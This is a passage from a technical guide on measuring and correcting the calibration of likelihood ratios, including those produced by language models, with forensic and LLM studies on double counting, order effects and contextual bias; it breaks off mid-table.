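- One fraudulent and one genuine invoice have an LR of 0.5. The algorithm changes both to 1.
- The next three LRs are 2, 10 and 20, but the highest of them belongs to a genuine invoice. The algorithm pools the three because they are in the wrong order. Two are fraudulent and one is genuine, so all three get an LR of 2.
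- The highest LR, 100, belongs to a fraudulent invoice and becomes infinite.

The Cllr of the new values is 0.59, which is the discrimination loss, the part that can't be removed without changing the ranking. The remaining 0.34 is the calibration loss. If the misleading 20 had been a 2, the discrimination loss would have been 0.50 and the calibration loss 0.08, so most of the improvement would have come from better calibration.

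An evaluator can't tell from a large calibration loss whether the model overstates or understates evidence, or in which kinds of case. Van Lierop and colleagues therefore recommend also looking at the full set of LRs. Forensic scientists usually do this with two plots.

### Tippett plots

A Tippett plot has the logarithm of the LR on its horizontal axis and one curve for each hypothesis. At any LR, the H₁ curve shows what share of the H₁ cases received that value or less, and the H₂ curve shows what share of the H₂ cases received that value or more. For the eight invoices, both curves are at 25% where the LR is 1, because the model misjudged the direction of the evidence for one of the four invoices in each group.

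In a good system, the curves are far apart and have short tails on the wrong side of an LR of 1. Calibrated LRs average 1 when H₂ is true, so at most 10% of them can be 10 or higher. If the H₂ curve is well above 10% at an LR of 10 in a large test, the model is overstating the evidence.

*Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* gives another rule, that the curves of a perfectly calibrated system cross at an LR of 1. This is true when the two curves mirror each other, but not in general. The LRs for the loaded die were exactly right, yet their curves cross at 0.8. A crossing at 1 doesn't establish calibration either. Squaring every LR from a calibrated system whose curves cross at 1 would overstate the strength of the evidence without moving the crossing.

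### Empirical cross-entropy plots

Cllr describes performance at even prior odds, and an empirical cross-entropy plot extends it to others. With O for the prior odds, the height of the curve is:

P(H₁) × average of log₂(1 + 1/(LR × O)) over H₁ cases + P(H₂) × average of log₂(1 + LR × O) over H₂ cases

At O = 1, this measure equals Cllr. A second curve shows the result of always answering "LR 1", and a useful system should stay below it. Forensic papers abbreviate the measure to ECE, but machine-learning researchers use ECE for expected calibration error.

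The plot can show that a model's LRs are worse than ignoring the evidence at some prior odds, even when their Cllr is below 1. In the invoice example, the model scores 0.93 at even prior odds, better than the 1 scored by a model that ignores the evidence. But if only 1 invoice is fraudulent for every 100 genuine ones, the model scores 0.111, and ignoring the evidence scores a better 0.080. Almost all invoices are then genuine, so the false alarm with an LR of 20 outweighs the help the model gives elsewhere.

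### Values that forensic systems reach

Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated and semi-automated LR systems. Eighty of them reported Cllr, including nearly all those on speaker recognition and none of those on DNA. The values varied widely, even within a field:

| Field | Cllr |
|---|---|
| Speaker recognition | 0.0002 to 0.98 |
| Face comparison | 0.12 to 1.66 |
| Glass, paint and other materials | mostly below 0.4 |
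| Signatures | mostly around 0.6 |

These numbers flatter the field somewhat, because the reviewers kept only the best system for each dataset.

*Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (Vergeer, 2026) gives more recent figures for glass. One system that compares the chemical elements in glass fragments reached 0.15, and another, tested on similar casework glass, reached 0.021. The second corrects its LRs in a separate final step, while the first relies on its model of the glass being right.

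No single Cllr value can serve as a pass mark for every kind of evidence. Two signatures may carry so little information that a Cllr of 0.6 is close to the best anyone could do, but the same value would be poor for glass. Cllr also depends on the choice of test cases, which van Lierop and colleagues suspect may affect it more than the choice of method. They want researchers to test their systems on shared public datasets. Someone testing a language model can make a similar comparison by giving the same cases to human experts or a simple statistical model.

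A Cllr above 1 is a clear failure, because a user starting from even prior odds would do better without the LRs. A value below 1 is only a weak recommendation, as the invoices showed.

### Morrison's objection to measuring calibration

The PAV algorithm fits its new LRs to the same cases it then scores. When there are few cases, it fits chance patterns in them along with any real ones. For the eight invoices, it turned an LR of 100 into an infinite one only because no genuine invoice ranked higher. This makes the discrimination loss look too small and the calibration loss too large.

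*In the context of forensic casework, are there meaningful metrics* (Morrison, 2021) measured this effect with simulated systems. One simulation ran 10,000 tests, each with 50 same-source and 1,225 different-source comparisons. The calibration loss was usually well above 0, although the calibration method suited the data and should have left almost no error. Morrison also simulated perfectly calibrated systems that differed only in how well they separated the two groups. A good measure would have rated them all the same, but their typical calibration losses differed by a factor of 27. A newer measure, devPAV, which averages the distance between the reported LRs and the PAV values, varied by a factor of 5.

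Morrison concludes that courts don't need such a measure and should instead ask whether the expert calibrated the system using a suitable method and data that resemble the case. A Cllr above 1 or a Tippett plot would show any gross failure.

The argument is strongest for the situation Morrison had in mind, in which an expert presents a system that already includes a calibration step. Morrison expressly excludes uncalibrated systems, research and the choice between systems. A language model that states LRs in text has no calibration step, so its errors may be far larger than those PAV creates by overfitting. Calibration loss has also been useful in research. It made up 70% of the Cllr of 0.15 for glass, which led Vergeer to train a similar model directly on Cllr. On average, that model's Cllr was 4.5 times lower than that of earlier systems of the same type.

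To limit the overfitting, some speaker-recognition researchers replaced PAV with logistic regression, which can only shift and scale the log LRs. In Morrison's simulations, the resulting calibration losses were much closer to 0. An evaluator can also simulate a perfectly calibrated assessor on the same number of cases and compare its calibration loss with the language model's. If the language model's loss is no larger, the test provides no evidence of miscalibration.

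### How many cases a strong claim needs

Suppose a model doesn't report "LR 1,000" for any of 300 genuine invoices. If its true rate of such false reports were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, but can't rule out a rate just under that.

Even if the model gives the report for every fraudulent invoice, the test supports an LR of only 1/0.01, or 100. If it gives the report for half of them, the supported LR is 50. The model's LR of 1,000 may be correct, but this test can't show that.

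The upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, which gives the following:

| H₂ cases with no false report | Upper limit on the false-report rate | Largest LR the test can support |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 33 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 |

A single false report in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%, so the test supports an LR of at most 63.

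Even perfect results on the 376 or so patients without sepsis in Gao and colleagues' records would support an LR of only about 125.

These figures assume independent cases. Researchers often make many pairs from a few sources. For example, 50 speakers give 1,225 different-speaker pairs, but one speaker with an unusual voice affects 49 of them, so the full set carries less information than 1,225 independent cases. Similarly, giving a model the same invoice in ten wordings shows how much its answers vary, but still counts as one case.

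### Recalibration by logistic regression

If a model's LRs are wrong in a consistent way, an evaluator can correct them. The usual method is logistic regression, which fits a straight line:

log LR = a + b × s

Here s is the logarithm of the model's original LR, which forensic scientists call a score. The shift a corrects a general bias towards one hypothesis. The slope b corrects overstatement if it is below 1 and understatement if it is above 1. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, a reported LR of 100 becomes 10. Murphy applied this kind of correction, without the shift, by raising LRs to the power 0.35.

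Applying a slope of 0.5 to the eight invoices lowers their Cllr from 0.93 to 0.79. But that isn't a fair test, because it uses the same invoices to choose the slope and to judge it. Researchers should fit the line on one set of cases and calculate Cllr on another.

If the groups in the fitting set differ in size, its prior odds must also be removed. *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (McCarthy, van Zandwijk and colleagues, 2025) does this by dividing the fitted posterior odds by the prior odds in the training data. The system it describes estimates how strongly a phone's movement records favour one activity over another, such as driving over running. It gave useful LRs for 167 of 171 pairs of activities. The researchers put each person's data entirely in either the training set or the test set, so the system couldn't benefit from recognising someone's habits.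 But they fitted the correction to the data they had used to train the scoring model, where its scores may be unusually good. Morrison recommends a separate set for that step.

Logistic regression can't correct every pattern of error. If a model is accurate up to an LR of 10 but exaggerates everything above it, a straight line that corrects the large LRs will distort the small ones. It also can't correct an infinite LR, which stays infinite whatever the shift or slope.

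### Bi-Gaussianized calibration

Morrison later proposed a method that isn't limited to a straight line. It starts from an example of perfect calibration, in which the natural logarithms of the LRs form two bell curves with the same variance, σ². The curve for H₁ is centred at σ²/2 and the curve for H₂ at −σ²/2. For σ = 3, the centres correspond to LRs of 90 and 1/90, and the Cllr is 0.24.

One version of the method has three steps:

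1. Recalibrate the training scores by logistic regression and calculate their Cllr.
2. Find the perfectly calibrated pair of curves that has the same Cllr.
3. Rank the original scores without regard to which hypothesis is true, and give each one the LR that has the same rank in the target curves.

In Morrison's tests on simulated and real data, this method gave better calibration than logistic regression and a similar Cllr. It also avoided the overfitting of PAV, which can't give sensible values for scores outside its training range.

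Nobody appears to have tried the method on LRs that a language model states in text, and it may work poorly on them. A model that answers "10" for a third of all cases gives those cases the same rank, and the method can't separate them.

### Shrinkage towards 1

Small samples can make any of these methods overstate the evidence. Morrison and Poh, in *Avoiding overstating the strength of forensic evidence*, compare three ways to move LRs towards 1 when data are scarce:

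- A Bayesian model treats the averages and spreads of the scores as uncertain. With few data, its curves become broader and flatter, so their ratio stays closer to 1.
- Regularized logistic regression adds invented data points that favour neither hypothesis. These reduce the slope, and their influence fades as the number of real cases grows.
- Empirical lower and upper bounds cap the LRs. The cap is the point at which one additional misleading LR would make the system worse for decisions than always answering 1.

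With 300 H₂ cases, one additional misleading LR would make the rate 1 in 301, so the upper cap can't be much above 300. The previous calculation gave a stricter limit of 100 because it allows for the chance that the 300 cases produced no misleading LRs just by luck.

Some forensic statisticians object to any correction of LRs after the fact. They think poor calibration shows that the model is wrong and that the right response is to build a better one. Vergeer partly agrees. An LR for glass should compare how similar two fragments are with how common such glass is, and an adjusted LR no longer has that meaning. But adjusted LRs are more accurate and lead to better decisions.

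The loss matters less for a language model, because its stated LR may never have come from such a comparison. After recalibration, the evidence is the model's report, and the new LR measures how much more often the model gives such a report when H₁ is true than when the alternative is true. Ypma treated a firearm examiner's "identification" in the same way.

### Why corrections fail on new kinds of case

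A correction is reliable only to the extent that the cases used to fit it resemble the case at hand. Suppose a model exaggerates the strength of evidence in invoices, and the evaluator fits a slope of 0.5. If the same model judges employment contracts accurately, the correction will turn a well-founded LR of 100 into 10. If the model instead exaggerates more with contracts than with invoices, the corrected LR will still be too high.

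Morrison describes a real case of poor matching. The police recordings contained West Yorkshire accents, and some came from a hidden microphone in a car with engine and traffic noise. But the expert had adjusted the voice comparison system with clear recordings of people who spoke standard southern English. If the test recordings had come from the same source as those clear recordings, every score could have looked good, because no measure of performance can reveal a mismatch with the real case if the test cases share it.

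Bi-Gaussianized calibration uses a more flexible curve, but that doesn't help here because the curve is fitted to the same unsuitable cases. Shrinkage can allow for having too few cases, but it doesn't correct for unsuitable ones. A cap on the LR based on 30,000 clear recordings would permit a very high LR for a noisy recording.

A new version of a language model may also count as a new kind of case, since an update can change how strongly the model reacts to the same clue. Checking an old correction takes fewer fresh cases than fitting a flexible new correction.

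### Likelihood ratios for authorship

The most thorough tests of likelihood ratios from language models concern authorship verification, the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. In these tests, a program calculates the ratios from a model's internal numbers instead of asking the model for its judgment.

The study of Japanese blogs used 2,287 authors with two posts each, all about 1,000 characters long. The researchers trained two versions of RoBERTa, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers, to give similar lists for texts by the same author. They also counted stylistic features such as pairs of characters and the placement of commas. Logistic regression turned the results into LRs:

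| System | Cllr |
|---|---|
| Best single set of stylistic counts | 0.47 |
| Best single language model | 0.39 |
| Both language models | 0.36 |
| Both language models and three sets of counts | 0.32 |

The calibration loss of the best combination was only 0.03. The strongest misleading LR it gave to texts by different authors was about 65.

Yet the same system gave one pair of texts by the same author an LR of about 10²⁸, which is higher than is typical even for DNA. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* calls this value implausible. Cllr could not have revealed the problem, because an LR of 10,000 in the correct direction already receives almost no penalty, and one of 10²⁸ receives only slightly less. A low calibration loss therefore doesn't show that the largest LRs are reliable, and some form of cap is also needed.

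In *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) tested a method called LambdaG on fifteen collections of English texts. LambdaG uses n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it and are much simpler than the models behind chatbots. It first replaces most content words with their parts of speech, so that "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N". It then trains one model on the suspect's known writing and 30 on sentences by other people. For each word of the disputed text, it compares the probability from the suspect's model with those from the others, then adds up the logarithms of the ratios.

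The total has the form of a log LR but is far too large. The highest value was about 3,322, which would mean an LR of 10³³²². The raw scores had a Cllr above 1 on all twelve collections that the method's developers had used. Barlow and colleagues suspect that repetition is the main cause, because the method counts each use of a favourite phrase as new evidence. Counting repeats this way could also help an impostor who overuses the habits of the person they are imitating. Jamie Starbuck, who impersonated his wife Debbie in writing, copied her use of semicolons but used more of them than she did.

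Barlow and colleagues tried two corrections that need no training cases. One divides the score by the square root of the number of words in the disputed text. The other, the hapax correction, multiplies the score by the share of words that occur only once. For a score of 100 on a 1,000-word text with 50 such words, they give log LRs of about 3.2 and 5, or LRs of about 1,500 and 100,000. Here is how they compare with logistic regression on five of the collections:

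| Texts | Logistic regression | Square root | Hapax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Enron emails | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Newspaper articles | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Academic papers | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

(All values are Cllr.)

The hapax correction did at least as well as logistic regression in 45% of tests. Logistic regression did best on long texts, with a Cllr below 0.005 in some tests. But on two collections with only 40 and 60 training comparisons, it sometimes produced a Cllr above 1. Barlow and colleagues attribute these failures to the small training sets.

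The hapax correction failed in a different way when the known writing sample was only about 100 words long. The researchers can't yet explain mathematically why the corrections work, and they have tested them only in English. An expert would still need cases with known answers to check either correction on a new type of text.

### Likelihood ratios that a model states in text

There is hardly any comparable evidence for models that state LRs, or the probabilities behind them, in their answers. No published study appears to have scored such LRs with Cllr.

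Some studies have come close to this kind of scoring. *Sui Generis* (2024) asked chatbots whether pairs of Latin texts had the same author, but reported accuracy and related measures instead of LRs. The test had equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs, so its results can be converted to LRs. In one set-up, 53% of the pairs that Mistral Large attributed to the same author matched. The LR of that answer was 0.53/0.47, or about 1.1, so it was almost worthless as evidence. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did better, but all these models are now old.

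Imran and colleagues calculated LRs from token probabilities, but compared them only with the models' own updates. *Truth in Contrast* had known answers and averaged its log LRs over five pairs of prompts, but it scored the resulting probabilities rather than the LRs. Igoe and colleagues' slopes are closest to a calibration test of this kind, but a slope can't show how often a model gives a very large LR for a false hypothesis, the error that Cllr penalizes most.

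The good results for authorship don't carry over to likelihood ratios that a chatbot states. The authorship systems produce finely graded scores, and most of them learn a correction from hundreds of cases or more. A chatbot tends to give round numbers and may answer differently when asked again.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* elicits probabilities in two ways. It reads token probabilities from models that answer immediately, and asks models that reason first to write their probabilities down. An evaluator who compares two models using different methods should calculate Cllr with both methods on at least one of the models. Otherwise, a difference between the methods could be mistaken for a difference between the models.

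Zeros like those Vitali and Banaji found would also need careful handling, because the floor that replaces them would largely determine the Cllr. The penalty for each misleading answer would be about 6 if the floor limited the LR to 60, but about 18 if it allowed an LR of 300,000.

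## Combining several clues without counting the same evidence twice

Most cases contain more than one clue, and a model can give each clue the right LR but still get the combined LR wrong. If two clues overlap, multiplying their LRs counts the shared evidence twice. For example, ten clues with an LR of 2 each multiply to about 1,000, but if all ten repeat the same fact, the combined LR should be only 2.

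### When to multiply likelihood ratios

For two clues, A and B, the rules of probability give:

LR(A and B) = LR(A) × LR(B given A)

LR(B given A) = P(B | A, H₁) / P(B | A, H₂)

An evaluator can replace the second factor with the ordinary LR of B if the clues are conditionally independent, meaning that knowing whether A is present doesn't change the probability of B either among cases where H₁ is true or among cases where H₂ is true. The clues may still often occur together in the full set of cases. For example, spelling mistakes and changed bank details might both be common in fraudulent invoices and rare in genuine ones, yet be unrelated within each group.

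Suppose that a change of bank details has an LR of 10, as in the earlier invoice example, and that 50% of fraudulent invoices and 5% of genuine ones show a new phone number. The phone number's LR is also 10, but multiplying the two to get 100 would count some of the evidence twice. A genuine supplier often changes banks because it has moved or has a new owner, and it may change its phone number for the same reason. If 40% of genuine invoices with new bank details also have a new phone number, compared with 60% of fraudulent ones, the new phone number multiplies the LR by only 1.5, giving a combined LR of 15. With prior odds of 1 to 100, the probability of fraud is then 13%, whereas multiplying the two original LRs would give 50%.

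Dependence can also make the second clue stronger. If only 1% of genuine invoices with new bank details had a new phone number, the LR for the new phone number would be 60. So an evaluator shouldn't assume that related clues always count for less. It is better to include the earlier clues in the question, by asking the model how often a fraudulent invoice with new bank details also has a new phone number, and how often a genuine one does.

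This becomes impractical with dozens of clues. *Split the Labor* (2026) describes a shortcut that first sorts dependent sources into blocks and discounts the evidence within each block, then adds the log LRs of independent sources to the log prior odds. Someone still has to choose the blocks and discounts.

### The Sally Clark case

In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons, who had died just over a year apart. The paediatrician Roy Meadow testified that the chance of a cot death (a sudden, unexplained death) in a family like Clark's was 1 in 8,543. He gave the chance of two as the square of this figure, about 1 in 73 million.

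Squaring is correct only if one cot death in a family doesn't change the risk of another. Siblings share genes and usually a home, so a family that has had one cot death may well be at higher risk of a second. If the risk after a first death were 1 in 100, for example, the chance of two would be about 1 in 850,000, or 85 times the probability the jury heard.

Some newspapers then reported the 1 in 73 million as the chance that the deaths were natural, which is the prosecutor's fallacy. Two cot deaths in one family are very rare, but so are two murders, and the jury had to compare the two probabilities. Suppose one family in 500 million loses two babies to murder. Cot death would then be about 7 times as probable as murder, even using Meadow's figure.

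The Royal Statistical Society publicly objected to the calculation in 2001. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in 2003, mainly because a pathologist had not disclosed laboratory results that pointed to an infection in the younger child.

Correcting one of the two mistakes would have left the other. An evaluator can test a language model for the multiplication mistake by asking for the probability of a second event on its own, and then given that the first has happened. If the model gives the same probability both times for a second death in one family, it is treating the two deaths as independent.

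### Three reports from one source

Partial dependence is harder to handle than outright copying. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculate exactly how much evidence repeated reports from one source provide in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. In their example, each report on a yes-or-no question is right 65% of the time, so one report has an LR of 0.65/0.35 = 1.86.

They measure dependence as the correlation between two reports being correct. At 0, the reports make their errors independently, and at 1, the later reports only repeat the first. In between, the source has its own view of the answer, and each report passes on that view with some errors. At a dependence of 0.3, the source's view is right 74.9% of the time and each report misstates it 19.9% of the time. The probability that all three reports say "yes" is then:

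If the answer is yes: 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ ≈ 0.387

If the answer is no: 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ ≈ 0.135

The LR is 0.387/0.135, or about 2.9. The table gives the same calculation for all four levels of dependence that they used:

| Dependence | Equivalent number of independent reports | LR of three agreeing reports | Posterior from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6.4 | 86% |
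| 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.86 | 65% |

At 0.3, the second report has a likelihood ratio of about 1.39 given the first, and the third has a likelihood ratio of 1.12 given the other two, so each new report adds some evidence, but less than the one before.

The right discount depends on how many reports there are and whether they agree. To get the correct total at a dependence of 0.3, an evaluator must raise each LR to the power 0.57 for three agreeing reports but 0.76 for two. If two reports say "yes" and one says "no", there should be no discount, because the three together provide exactly as much evidence as one "yes" report at any dependence below 1.

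*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) points out that separate observations by one source are independent if its reliability is known, but not otherwise. Suppose a witness's accuracy is equally likely to be 90% or 50%. One statement has an LR of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and multiplying the LRs of two agreeing statements gives 5.4. The correct LR for the pair is (0.81 + 0.25)/(0.01 + 0.25), or about 4.1, because both statements could come from the same unreliable witness.

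### Telling a model to count each source once

A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this on 2,976 invented cases, 744 at each level of dependence. Each case had two sources with three reports each, and the prompt included the prior, the reliability of the reports, the level of dependence and the source of every report. The researchers could therefore calculate an exact posterior for each case, and they measured a model's error as the average squared distance between its probability and this posterior.

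At zero dependence, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both set to low reasoning effort, were almost always accurate without help. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact posterior in 743 of the 744 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 744.

The researchers then added an instruction to use only the earliest report from each source. Both models followed it in all 744 cases, and their error rose from almost nothing to 0.044, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 21 percentage points. The instruction made them discard four of the six reports, even though every report was separate evidence at zero dependence.

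Claude Haiku 5.5, with its reasoning mode off, usually obeyed too, but the instruction helped it in some cases and harmed it in others:

| Dependence | Error of the rule itself | Haiku's error, unaided | Haiku's error, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.044 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

A model that follows a rule replaces its own error with the rule's. Haiku gave too much weight to agreeing reports at every level of dependence, and treated three pure repetitions as 2.9 independent reports. The rule corrects this when dependence is high, but when dependence is low it discards more evidence than Haiku overcounted.

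GPT-6 Luna, run without reasoning, had the opposite problem of often repeating the prior. The instruction reduced its error at zero dependence from 0.079 to 0.065, even though Luna then matched the rule's answer in only 165 of the 744 cases, and in 164 of those the rule's answer was the prior. The instruction helped by moving some of Luna's other answers towards the exact posterior. Whether a model follows an instruction is therefore a poor guide to whether the instruction improves its probabilities.

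The wording of the rule also matters. Counting each source's majority view once, instead of its earliest report, would have an error of 0.019 at zero dependence, less than half that of the rule the researchers tested. They also tried a note saying that copies add nothing, that separate reports from one source may add something, and that the model should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped Haiku much less than the strict rule did when dependence was high.

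### When nobody discloses the dependence

In practice, a prompt rarely gives the correlation between two witnesses. Shao and colleagues repeated part of their test with the dependence described only in words and some of the other figures left out. When given the figures, Opus and Sol had both come within 0.001 of the original posterior in all 998 cases. In the repeat, Opus came that close in 319 cases and Sol in 435. Their accuracy had depended heavily on the disclosed numbers, although some of the loss was unavoidable because the models no longer had everything they needed to calculate that posterior.

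Other studies ask whether models notice repeated evidence at all. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave four older models news reports about invented people, so that the models had no knowledge of their own to rely on. They counted how often each model accepted 80 false claims:

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three reports in different words |
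|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The copies, which differed only in the name of the outlet, made the two smaller models accept claims much more often, while the increases for the Gemini models could be due to chance. All four models accepted true and false claims about invented people at about the same rate, so a verdict of "true" from any of them had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

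Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that consistently acted on the note, but it overcorrected. Three copies of a report provide no more evidence than the report itself, so the note should have brought acceptance back to about 64% rather than to zero. Gemini may have read the note as a hint that the story was false. In a test where every claim is false, this kind of overcorrection can look like good judgement. An evaluator should therefore include true claims and compare the model's answer after the note with its answer to a single report.

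Copies are common in real news. Metales and colleagues found that at least 18.9% of 200,000 articles had a near-duplicate at another outlet, mostly through news agencies, shared ownership or syndication. Software can remove these duplicates before the articles reach the model, but the researchers' text-matching program missed all 600 copies that language models had reworded.

Rewording is also a problem when the repeated evidence is scientific. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) used medical trials that had led to more than one publication. For example, two papers on the migraine drug erenumab came from the STRIVE trial, and a third came from a separate trial, ARISE. When they asked GPT-5.5 which paper was independent of the first STRIVE paper, it correctly chose the ARISE paper in all ten attempts. But when they asked it in a new chat to assess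 the evidence with the second STRIVE paper added, it marked that paper as independent confirmation in all five attempts.

The same thing happened with the two other drug treatments in the main test. GPT-5.5 did recognise exact copies and never counted them as new evidence. This agrees with Kawada and Kellis, who found that most models heavily discount exact repetitions. A document with a new title and some new details but the same patients is a harder case.

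In each of two further examples, GPT-5.5 counted the same evidence twice in four attempts in five, but never did so when it was given trial identifiers and told to group papers by trial. It still counted the independent trials. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, made the mistake every time even with the instruction. The study covers only a few treatments and repeats attempts on the same inputs, so we can't tell from it how common the mistake is.

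In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) found a similar gap between recognising a fact about the evidence and using it. They gave 13 models invented disputes between two sources, one of which had been right in 7 of 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the sources' track records never changed its average choice. GPT-6 Sol also identified the more reliable source, and it always switched sides after the swap.

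They also compared two messages that relayed the same observation with two that relayed separate observations. This difference changed the share of choices for one side by 75 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 42 for GPT-6 Sol. When the evidence was arranged differently, the share changed by 70 points for GPT-5.4 but by less than one for GPT-6 Sol, so a model that allows for a shared source in one test may not do so in another.

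These figures show that a model responds to dependence, but not whether it responds by the right amount, because the disputes had no exact answer. *Copies or Sources?*, a 2026 study that Shao and colleagues discuss, compares models with an exact posterior for independent sources. It also found that statements about where documents came from can make a model discount truly distinct ones by 0.04 to 0.12 in log odds. That lowers the odds by at most about 11%, much less than ignoring four of six reports would.

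Dividing the same amount of evidence into more or fewer records can change how much weight a model gives it. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small open models 160 words of evidence for one answer, either as a single record or as four records of 40 words. When all the words came from one source, splitting them into four records raised the probability of that answer by 10 to 33 percentage points. When the words came from four sources, merging them into one record lowered it by 9 to 32 points.

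Part of this effect came from the extra headings and separators. When the researchers gave both versions the same number of slots and the same length, the differences shrank to between 1 and 13 points, but all stayed in the same direction. An evaluator who turns a case file into a list of clues should therefore divide it by source rather than by page or paragraph, and check whether dividing it differently changes the answer.

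### The order of the clues

If a model conditions each clue on the earlier ones correctly, the order makes no difference to the total:

LR(A) × LR(B given A) = LR(B) × LR(A given B)

In the invoice example, the change of bank details has an LR of 10, and the phone number then multiplies that by 1.5. If the phone number comes first, it has the LR of 10 and the bank details multiply that by 1.5. A clue's contribution depends on its position, but the combined LR is 15 in either order. An evaluator can therefore check a model for order effects without knowing the right answer, by shuffling the clues and comparing the final probabilities.

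Many models fail this check. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compares a language model with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates an unknown curve from a few measured points. The Gaussian process reaches the same final state whatever order it receives the points in, but the language model's final answers depended on the order.

Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of when events happened from the effect of where the prompt mentioned them. A model should respond to the timing, because a later event can be better evidence about the present, but not to the position in the text. Changing only the position shifted the choices of Qwen3.5-27B by 44 points and those of InternVL3.5-14B by 39. The shift was 14 points for GPT-5.4, 2 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.2 for GPT-6 Sol, so the effect is not inevitable in language models.

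Changing the prompt can reduce the order effect. In a second experiment, Qwen3.5-27B had an order effect of 42 points with the original prompt and 7 points when the prompt restated the relevant facts at the end. But adding irrelevant text of similar length also reduced the effect to 16 points, which means much of the improvement did not come from clearer evidence. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, restating the facts increased the order effect.

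Averaging over several orders gives a steadier answer, but the average can hide large differences between orders. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B gave four records 41 points more weight than one merged record in the original order, and 50 points less in the reverse order. The average difference was only 4 points. An evaluator should report the spread across orders as well as the average, and treat a model with a large spread as unreliable for any single case.

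### A baseline that only counts clues

A method that ignores dependence between clues can still choose the right answer fairly often. In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025) built one for 719 multiple-choice questions that ask for the most likely diagnosis. GPT-4o picked out five findings from each question, such as "double vision". A program then counted how often each finding appeared near each possible diagnosis in a large collection of text. It treated these counts as probabilities and multiplied them as if the findings were independent given the diagnosis, a method known as naive Bayes.

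The researchers compared this method with models trained on the same text or a close reproduction of it:

| Text collection | Counting method | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 46.7% | 44.1% (OLMo 7B) |
| RedPajama | 44.5% | 47.0% (LLaMA 65B) |

Guessing would score 20%. Both language models are old and far weaker than current ones, so today's models may do better than counting. The result also doesn't show that the old models worked by counting. OLMo and the counting method were both right on 24.8% of the questions, not much more than the 20.6% expected if their successes were unrelated.

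The method often counts the same evidence more than once. For a patient with myasthenia gravis, a disease that causes muscle weakness, the five findings included "difficulty climbing stairs", "muscle weakness" and "diminished motor strength". These largely describe one symptom, but the program multiplied them as if they were three separate clues. It still chose the right diagnosis because the repeated symptom favoured it.

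When Jia and colleagues converted the scores into probabilities, the top diagnosis received a probability above 99% in 27.4% of the questions, but it was correct in only 59.4% of those. Crude counts probably explain some of this overconfidence, but multiplying the evidence from overlapping findings would also produce it. A diagnosis test should therefore record the model's probabilities and include cases in which several findings describe the same symptom.

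## Testing whether irrelevant information changes the model's assessment

A model might weigh a clue correctly in isolation but give it a different likelihood ratio when the case file also mentions a confession or the user's suspicions. Forensic scientists call this contextual bias, a change in an assessment caused by information irrelevant to the question. The best-known evidence comes from fingerprint examiners who unknowingly judged the same prints twice.

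### Examiners who judged the same prints twice

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested five fingerprint examiners who had agreed to take part in an experiment at an unspecified time within the next year. A colleague gave each examiner two prints and said that the FBI had wrongly matched them after the Madrid bombings. The prints actually came from a case in which the same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. Two experts who knew nothing about the study had confirmed that match.

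The examiners were instructed to ignore the background and look only at the prints. One examiner again declared a match, three now said the prints did not match, and one said they held too little information to decide.

Five examiners are a very small sample. Dror and colleagues argued that even if they had tested ten times as many and nobody else had changed their mind, the rate of changed decisions would still be roughly 10%. A more serious weakness is that no examiner saw an old pair again without the misleading story, so some of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency.

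Dror and Charlton added that control in a second experiment. Six examiners each received eight pairs from their own past cases. Four of the pairs came with a story, for example that the suspect had confessed or was in custody during the crime. The story always pointed away from the examiner's earlier conclusion.

| Earlier conclusion | Changed without a story | Changed with a story |
|---|---|---|
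| Match | 1 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| No match | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

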